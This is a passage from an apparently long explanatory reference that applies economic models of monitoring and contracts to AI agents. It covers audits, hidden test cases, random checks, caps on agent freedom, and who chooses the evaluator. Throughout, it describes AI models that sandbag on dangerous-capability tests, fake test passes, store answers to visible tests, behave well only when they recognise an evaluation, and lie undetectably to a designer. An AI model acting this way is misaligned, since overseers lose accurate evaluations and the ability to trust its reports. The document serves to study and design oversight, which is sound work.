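Offering a choice of caps doesn't help, because more biased agents would choose the looser ones. The average loss with the best cap is

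(μ² + σ²) − (2/3)(μ² + σ²)^(3/2) − (2/3)E[β³]

Alignment and interpretability are substitutes in the choice of cap, which depends only on the sum μ² + σ², so a developer can justify the same amount of freedom by reducing either term. But they are complements in value, since each is worth more when there is more of the other. The table shows this for a bias that is equally likely to be σ above or below its mean.

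| Mean bias | Loss with σ = 0.2 | Loss with σ = 0 | Value of removing the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0568 | 0.0540 | 0.0028 |
| 0.2 | 0.0436 | 0.0293 | 0.0142 |

Removing the uncertainty is worth five times as much when the mean bias is 0.2. The best cap gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, so knowing that the freedom is safe is more valuable. When the mean bias is high, the cap already limits the damage from the worst agents.

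This result depends on an unusual meaning of interpretability, in which it lowers the variance of the agents' bias without changing the mean. That replaces a mixture of good and bad agents with uniformly middling ones. In the model this can be harmful, because the developer loses the agents with little bias, which make good use of their freedom. Interpretability research more often tries to find out which kind of agent the developer has. If a probe of the model's internals revealed the exact bias, the developer could set a cap of 1 − β for each agent. That would be worth 0.0108 when the mean bias is 0.3 and 0.0062 when it is 0.2, so the ranking reverses. For this family of distributions, learning the bias is always worth more when the mean bias is higher. Better alignment therefore raises the value of a more uniform training process and lowers the value of inspecting the finished model.

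### Limiting what an AI of unknown alignment can influence

If an evaluation can't separate good agents from bad ones, the developer can still decide how much to rely on the agent. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that may be perfectly aligned or may want to do as much harm as possible. In the paper's model, a designer controls what information the AI sees, and so how many decisions it can influence.

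Suppose 40 percent of patients need a treatment. Treating a patient who needs it gains 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated yields 0. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The designer can give the AI a fact about each patient that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and ask it how this fact relates to the need for treatment.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer can't detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60 percent is the expected 40 percent, so the designer treats the whole larger group and loses 0.6.

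The designer can limit the damage by choosing a fact that singles out just under 20 percent of patients. The AI can no longer get the larger group treated, because even if everyone who needs treatment were in that group, they would make up less than half of it. The best result is now a gain of about 0.2, and the worst is a loss of about 0.2. Among these options, a designer that puts less than half of its weight on the best case should tell the AI nothing. If the weight is between half and two-thirds, the designer should provide this less revealing fact, and if it is more than two-thirds, the more revealing one.

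When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the possible gain and loss are equal however much the AI can influence. The designer should therefore give the AI either full information or none, depending on which case has more weight.

Unlike Bergemann and colleagues, Fudenberg and Liang don't try to make the AI reveal anything about itself. Their approach needs no estimate of the AI's bias and works even if the AI is hostile in every way the data permit. This makes it too cautious for an AI with a small bias, which would do far less harm than the worst case assumes. The protection also depends entirely on data the designer already trusts, here the fact that 40 percent need treatment.

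### Commitment and foresight

The models differ in what the developer has to promise and what the agent has to anticipate.

| Model | What the developer must stick to | What the agent must foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging on an evaluation | How often it uses the score, and how much a high score restricts deployment | The rule, and what later deployment is worth |
| One gameable record | A weaker response than the data justify | How much its permissions depend on the record |
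| Several records in one score | The formula, and withholding the separate records | How much the score depends on each record |
| Caps on actions | The cap that follows each result | Which result brings the looser cap |
| Limited information | Acting on the AI's report as if it were true | How each possible report would change the decision |

In the model of caps, the promise is more demanding when capable agents are more biased, because the developer then has to keep the same cap for an agent that has just shown itself to be capable. An agent that doubts the promise will sandbag. When capable agents are less biased, the developer wants to impose the promised caps anyway. Tian leaves limited commitment to later work.

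The evidence that models have the necessary foresight is partial. Experiments that tell models the consequences of a high score show that models can act on a rule they know. They don't show that a model would work out an unstated rule, or hold back by the exact amount that maximises its payoff. Bergemann and colleagues cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that frontier models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance, which is a first step towards such reasoning.

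A developer can also end up with models that sandbag without foresight. Suppose that half of the versions of a model hold back by 0.54 out of habit and the other half perform honestly, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. If the developer releases only versions that score 0.46 or less on a test of dangerous capabilities, every version that holds back passes, but only 46 percent of the honest ones do. About 68 percent of the released versions then hold back, and more than half of those have abilities above 0.46.

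## How to choose what to monitor, how closely and how openly

A developer can usually change how it monitors an agent. It can buy audits or more data, and it can choose how much to tell the agent about the tests. The value of each purchase depends on how the agent responds to it.

### Adding an audit

In the bonus example, the principal has to pay 3.15 on average for honest work when faking a pass costs the agent 0.3. Suppose the principal now audits some of the passes, catches a fake with probability *d* and then withholds the bonus. A faker's chance of getting the bonus falls from 0.7 to 0.7(1 − d), so the agent works if

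0.9w − 1 ≥ 0.7(1 − d)w − 0.3

and the smallest sufficient bonus is

w = 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7d)

As before, the bonus can't fall below 1.43.

| Chance of catching a fake | Bonus | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 2.33 |
| 0.2 | 2.06 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| 0.41 or more | 1.43 | 1.29 |

The first few audits save the most, and auditing beyond 0.41 saves nothing more. Because the agent works in every row, the audits never find a fake. A developer that judged the audits by how many fakes they found would cancel them, and expected pay would rise back to 3.15.

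The audits are worth buying if each review costs less than about 1.9, assuming that a review always exposes a fake and that the principal reviews a random share of the passes. If a review costs 1, the principal should review 41 percent of the passes, for a total cost of 1.66 per task including pay. That is less than the 2.0 it pays with the old monitor, which the agent can't fake. If a review costs 4, the best share is 21 percent and the total is 2.57, so the principal should go back to the old monitor.

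A developer that trains its own model needs much less auditing, because it can set large rewards without giving anything up. Suppose faked work passes 95 percent of the time and honest work passes 90 percent of the time. Without audits, no reward is large enough to make the agent do the work. Once the developer catches more than 5.3 percent of fakes, faking earns the reward less often than honest work does, so a large enough reward makes the agent do the work. At a catch rate of 10 percent, a reward of 15.6 is enough.

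The developer has to score the faked attempts it catches as failures. If it discards them instead, as Cursor once discarded broken tool calls, 94 percent of the remaining faked attempts still pass, and training continues to favour faking.

### How much detail to collect

Agents produce far more data than anyone can read, so the principal has to decide how finely to sort it. Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study a principal that sorts performance data into categories and pays more for processing when the categories are finer. One of their examples is a call centre that uses software to turn recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

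They find that the principal should sort the data by a single number, the bracketed term in Holmström's pay equation:

z = 1 − f_L/f_H

Higher values of z are stronger evidence of work. The best categories are intervals of z, with higher pay for higher intervals and no pay for the lowest.

In the worked example, z is equally likely to be anything between −½ and ½ when the agent works. The agent's utility from pay is the square root of the pay, and if working lowers its utility by 1, the expected pay needed to get it to work is as follows.

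| Number of categories | Best cut-offs for z | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 27 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.07, 0.21, 0.36 | 24.5 |
| Unlimited | None | 24 |

With a pass–fail grade, the principal's cost is within 13 percent of what it would be with unlimited detail. If each extra category costs 1 to produce, the principal should stop at three categories. Putting the cut-off in the right place matters more than adding a category. Setting it at zero, which passes every record that gives any evidence of work, raises expected pay from 27 to 32.

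Li and Yang also find that when an agent has several tasks, the principal should put more resources into assessing the ones the agent is more tempted to shirk. As information becomes easier to process, the best ratings become finer. They cite surveys in which manufacturers with better information technology graded their employees on finer scales.

Another way to economise is to stop collecting data once the answer is clear enough. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, study a principal that watches a noisy stream of results and pays for every moment of watching. It keeps a running score, equal to the agent's output so far minus the average output by that time of an agent working as intended. Under fairly general conditions on the agent's aversion to risk, the principal should stop when the score reaches an upper or lower threshold, paying a single bonus at the upper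 one and only the base wage at the lower one.

If the thresholds are H above zero and L below it, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, a working agent reaches the upper one first with probability L/(H + L), after watching that lasts HL on average. The bonus has to be worth

c′(1/H + 1/L)

to the agent, where c′ is the marginal cost of effort. Doubling both thresholds therefore halves the bonus, measured in utility, but quadruples the amount of watching.

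The principal in this model already knows how hard the agent works, because it designed the contract to produce that effort. It gathers data only to keep the incentive in place, so it has to commit to gathering them. If a developer stops testing an AI model because it has always behaved well, a model that anticipates this loses that incentive to keep behaving well.

### Ranking monitors when data are plentiful

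With thousands of records, almost any informative monitor can tell working from shirking, and the question becomes how quickly it does so. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, assume that a single choice by the agent generates n independent records. They measure how much more the principal pays than it would if it could see the action, and find that this excess shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−nD), where

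D = Σ_x f_dev(x) ln[f_dev(x)/f_work(x)]

Here f_work(x) is the probability of record x when the agent works, and f_dev(x) is its probability when the agent takes some action it finds easier. If there are several such actions, D is calculated for the one hardest to detect. The ranking doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk or on exactly how hard it finds each action.

In the bonus example, D is 0.38 for the old monitor. For the new one, D is 1.36 if the agent can't fake, so one record from the new monitor is worth about 3.6 from the old. If the agent can fake, faking becomes the hardest action to detect and D falls to 0.15, so the principal needs two and a half times as many records from the new monitor as from the old. If fakes pass exactly as often as honest work, D is zero and no amount of data helps.

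Frick and colleagues also find that a pass–fail contract shrinks the excess as fast as any other contract, provided the pass mark is very lenient. In their example, a working agent gets a good record 70 percent of the time and a shirker 30 percent, and the lenient rule passes any agent with more than 31 percent good records. With 100 records, a working agent almost never fails, but more than a third of shirkers pass. As in Mirrlees's example, the principal makes up for this by making the penalty for failure severe. With a pass mark of 60 percent, about 2 percent of working agents would fail through bad luck, and the principal would have to compensate working agents for that risk.

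A reward that rises linearly with the number of good records does much worse than a pass mark, because the excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. In the models where agents gamble or time their work, by contrast, a linear reward was best. A pass mark suits an agent that chooses how to work once, before any results arrive, but a coding agent that sees its test results as it works can change its approach when it is about to miss the mark.

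The argument for leniency depends on having to compensate the agent for risk, so it mostly doesn't apply to a developer who gives up nothing by rewarding the agent. The ranking is still useful to such a developer because D also measures how many records it takes to tell a faker from an honest worker.

### Paying for a second look

A principal can begin with a cheap monitor and pay for a better one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) gives the example of a customer buying AI-written code, who can compile it for almost nothing before deciding whether to hire a programmer for an expensive inspection. The contract states which results of the first check lead to an inspection and what the customer pays after each combination of results.

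Suppose the old monitor in the bonus example is free, and the principal can pay for a second check by the new monitor, whose errors are independent of the old one's. The principal runs the second check only if the agent passes the first, and pays the bonus only if the agent passes both. An agent that works gets the bonus with probability 0.72 and one that shirks gets it with probability 0.08, so expected pay falls from 2.0 to 1.13. The principal runs the second check on 80 percent of tasks, so it gains as long as each check costs less than about 1.09. Running both monitors on every task would lead to the same expected pay but increase monitoring costs by a quarter.

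If the agent can fake the second monitor's record, keeping the first result secret until the second look is complete saves the principal about 0.3 per task. Earlier, when both monitors ran at once and faking cost the agent 0.3, expected pay was 1.15. If the agent sees the first result before the second look, a shirker fakes only after a pass, which happens 40 percent of the time. Its average cost of faking then drops from 0.3 to 0.12, and the expected pay needed rises to 1.44.

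Sometimes inspection uses up the whole gain from delegating. In an example from Garbuz and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the agent 1. The first check reveals nothing, and an inspection that reveals everything costs the principal 1. The principal pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which leaves no gain.

Inspecting at random seems to solve this, but it leads to unrealistic contracts that promise enormous payments that almost never occur. As with random testing in the bonus example, a larger but rarer payment gives the agent the same incentive with less inspection. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that there is no best contract when inspection can be random, because the principal can always gain by inspecting more rarely and paying more when it does.

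Saig and colleagues therefore consider a rule that pay can never be higher after an inspection than without one. The agent gets its full pay unless an inspection reveals bad work. If the principal inspects with probability p, full pay has to be 1/p, so rarer inspections now mean higher pay on every task. If an inspection costs 4, the principal does best to inspect half the time and pay 2. This costs an average of 4 per task, compared with 5 if it always inspects. They also consider a principal that can't commit to a probability of inspection. Such a principal inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, but random inspection still helps in some cases.

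The experiment with short and long answers from the start of this reference comes from the same paper. If an answer that beats the reference answer is worth $2, the contract that inspects only short answers gives the customer an expected payoff of $1.00. Saig and colleagues also studied coding, using the success rates and costs of six OpenAI models on 500 real software bugs. The customer first sees the results of 2 tests and can then pay for a larger set of 8. When tests are cheap, the customer should pay for the larger set only if the agent passes both of the first tests. At higher prices, it should pay only if the agent fails both, and if the price rises further, it shouldn't buy the larger set at all. When Saig and colleagues varied the sizes of the two sets, the best combination was 3 initial tests and 17 further ones.

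In an earlier model, which Georgiadis and Szentes summarise, Ronald Dye (1986) found conditions under which the principal should buy a second signal only after a poor first one. For AI agents, when to buy a second signal also depends on which way the agent is likely to bias its record. The developer has reason to recheck successes if the agent fakes passes, and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities if it sandbags. The models in the coding study have fixed success rates, so they can neither fake passes nor sandbag.

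### Checks the agent can't predict

If checks follow a fixed schedule, an agent can learn when it is safe to misbehave. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou measured the effect of such a schedule on air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring stations measure particle pollution only once every six days, on dates that the government announces in advance. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite readings, which exist for both. Neither nature nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so pollution should be the same on both kinds of day unless people respond to the schedule.

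Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. This average difference is small, but it came mainly from periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaching the standard. The official record therefore understated pollution mainly in the periods that mattered most. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that the governments helped to coordinate the reductions.

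Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, works out the best timing of checks for a principal that can't use money as an incentive, such as a medical board that can only remove a physician's licence. The checks should come at random, so that the physician never knows the next day is safe, and a bad result should lead to loss of the licence. As time passes without a bad result, the checks should become rarer but more informative. A developer that can only grant or withdraw permissions is in a similar position if the agent cares about keeping them.

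Random timing doesn't help if the agent can recognise a check. In the audit example, the principal needs a 41 percent chance of catching a fake. Suppose it decides in advance which tasks to audit, and the agent can recognise half of the audited tasks. The agent then works honestly on the tasks it recognises, and the principal has to audit 59 percent of all tasks to keep the chance at 41 percent on the others. If the agent can recognise every audit, the principal has to audit every task. This is a serious problem with AI agents, given the evidence that models can often tell evaluations from real use.

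Unlike environmental regulators, developers can use software logs to choose which tasks to audit after the agent has finished them, so the agent can't recognise an audited task while working on it. Developers can also repeat Zou's comparison as an experiment, by giving the same model the same task with and without signs of a check.

### Hidden criteria

A principal can also keep the agent uncertain about which criteria will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service who can't predict the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when keeping the agent uncertain works better than telling it the criteria.

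Their agent has two tasks and finds one of them easier, but the principal doesn't know which. The principal wants effort on both. Suppose that a unit of effort on the harder task takes as much out of the agent as 1.25 units on the easier one, and let e₁ be effort on the easier task and e₂ effort on the harder one. The agent's cost is

(e₁ + 1.25e₂)²/2

If the principal announces a reward of 1 per point on each task, the agent puts 1 unit of effort into the easier task and none into the harder one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

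Now suppose the principal announces that it will toss a coin after the work is complete, then pay 2 per point on one task and nothing on the other. The average reward per point is still 1. A risk-averse agent will balance its effort to protect itself against the coin, and as long as it works on both tasks,

e₁ − e₂ = 0.11/r

where r is its aversion to risk. With r = 2, effort is 0.43 on the easier task and 0.37 on the harder one. With r = 0.1, the agent cares too little about the risk, so it puts 0.91 into the easier task and nothing into the other.

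Hiding the weights exposes honest agents to more risk too. An agent that divides its effort equally has the same expected pay whichever way the coin lands, but its pay depends on one noisy score instead of two. If each score has noise with variance s² and the errors are independent, the noise in its pay has variance 4s² instead of 2s², and the principal has to compensate it for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues find that hidden weights are worth this extra compensation when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it is very risk-averse and the scores are accurate. They also work well when the errors in the two scores are highly correlated, because basing pay on both would then do little to reduce risk. An announced contract is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, or doesn't care much about balance.

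This result carries over poorly to training. Reinforcement learning ordinarily raises average reward, and a coin toss between 2 and 0 has the same average as a certain reward of 1, so the coin toss doesn't train a model to balance its work. The developer can encourage balance openly, for example by basing the reward on the lower of the two scores. Ederer and colleagues exclude such contracts because they consider only linear ones, but they acknowledge that a complicated announced contract could do at least as well as the coin toss.

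Hiding the test cases, unlike hiding the weights, works even if the agent isn't risk-averse. An agent can't store answers to test cases it doesn't know, whereas the agent that built the fake C compiler stored answers to the tests it could see. But a hidden test used in training doesn't stay hidden for long, because each reward carries some information about what the test measures. A developer that wants to keep a test informative should use it rarely and keep it out of the reward.

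### Who chooses the measure

The agent often has some say in how the principal measures its work. Executives negotiate over their bonus criteria, and an AI provider may propose the benchmark its customers use to judge it. *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2022) shows that an agent can gain from this influence, much as the designer does in the model of Babichenko and colleagues, even if it can only make the record of the result less precise.

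Suppose a project is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the agent works, which costs the agent 0.2, and succeeds 40 percent of the time if the agent shirks. A principal that observes success has to pay 0.33 for it to get the agent to work. The principal keeps 0.67, and the agent gains 0.13 after its cost. If the agent can choose the indicator, it picks one that passes every success and also 44 percent of failures. The principal then has to pay 0.6, and the agent gains 0.4 after its cost. The principal keeps 0.4, the same as it would get by paying nothing and letting the agent shirk.

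The total gain is 0.8 either way, so the agent's choice of indicator shifts money from the principal to the agent without reducing the total. Mahzoon and colleagues prove that the agent never needs an indicator with more than two levels.

Real agents may also choose a monitor that will report in their favour. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. In a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state regulator, they randomly assigned auditors to about half the plants and paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

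Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment therefore measured the value of better monitoring after the plants had responded to it, but it changed several rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

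A developer that hires its own evaluators and can choose not to rehire them is in the same position as the Gujarat plants, and anyone who relies on the evaluations has the same reason to want someone other than the developer to assign and pay the evaluators. An automated grader doesn't depend on fees, but it can make consistent errors that the agent learns to exploit. Having people recheck a random sample of its grades serves the same purpose as the engineers' repeat measurements.

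### When it pays not to look

The case for acquiring information in any of these ways assumes that the principal will use it as promised. This promise is like a developer's commitment to underuse its data, and a principal that can't keep its promise may do better without the information.

In *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995), Jacques Crémer considers a principal that threatens to replace an agent after poor results. If the principal can find out why the results were poor, it may no longer want to carry out the threat. Suppose half of all agents are able. An able agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it shirks. Other agents succeed with probability 0.2 whether they work or shirk. The job lasts two periods, and the principal decides after the first whether to keep the agent.

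A principal that sees only the result replaces an agent that fails, because that agent has only a 20 percent chance of being able, while a new one has a 50 percent chance. This gives able agents a reason to work in the first period. A principal that sees ability directly keeps every able agent, even one that fails, so able agents shirk. If a success is worth 10, the principal that sees ability loses 2.0 from less work in the first period and gains only 0.2 from having better agents in the second.

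A developer faces the same temptation to be lenient if it has spent heavily on a model and can see that the model failed a safety test for a minor, fixable reason. But the loss in Crémer's argument arises only if the agent foresees the leniency and cares about the result. For a model that has merely learned habits, finding out why it failed is almost always useful.

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between observing what an agent does and observing the consequences. Suppose advisers have to recommend A or B, and A is right 60 percent of the time. Half of them are able and can tell which is right, while the others get a hint that is correct 70 percent of the time. None know which kind they are, and all want to appear able. If they all followed their information, able advisers would recommend A 60 percent of the time and the others 54 percent, so recommending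 A would make an adviser look slightly more likely to be able. A principal that judges advisers only by what they recommend therefore gives them all a reason to always recommend A, which is right 60 percent of the time. If the principal judges them by whether their recommendations turned out to be right, they follow their information and are right 85 percent of the time.

If a developer rewards a coding agent for working the way good programmers usually work, the agent might choose the conventional fix even when it has found evidence for an unusual one. The developer can avoid this by basing the reward on whether the fix works, if it can wait to find out.

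Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, shows that adding information can make incentives collapse completely. In the model, the principal watches the agent privately and reports a pass or a fail that nobody can verify. A fail can lead to dismissal, which destroys value. Zhu distinguishes a bad sign's statistical power from its incentive power. Statistical power depends on the ratio of the sign's probability when the agent shirks to its probability when the agent works, and it determines how much punishment a working agent suffers on average. Incentive power depends on the difference between those probabilities, and it determines how large the punishment has to be.

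Suppose that, compared with shirking, working leaves the agent worse off by 1 and the principal better off by 2. The principal sees only serious errors, which occur 2 percent of the time when the agent works and 12 percent when it shirks. A punishment of 10 is enough to make the agent work, and it destroys 0.2 of value on average. Now add a noisy sign of shirking that appears 50 percent of the time when the agent works and 65 percent when it shirks. For any given punishment, the agent has a stronger reason to work if either an error or the noisy sign triggers it, so the principal will punish on either, whatever it promised. A punishment of 5.5 is now enough, but a working agent suffers it 51 percent of the time, which destroys 2.8 on average. That is more than the work is worth, so the two sides agree on a contract without punishment, and the agent shirks.

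In Zhu's model, it helps to check a running total less often, which discards the detail. The interval has to be long enough for the total to be good evidence, but short enough for the agent to care about the next check. Holding back the full information and releasing it in batches doesn't help, because the principal responds only to the newest part.

The collapse depends on private evidence and a report that nobody can check. Both are present when a manager reads an agent's logs and decides case by case whether it has misbehaved. A developer can avoid this by writing the rule for judging misbehavior into software, fixing which records count, and letting someone else verify that the software applied the rule.
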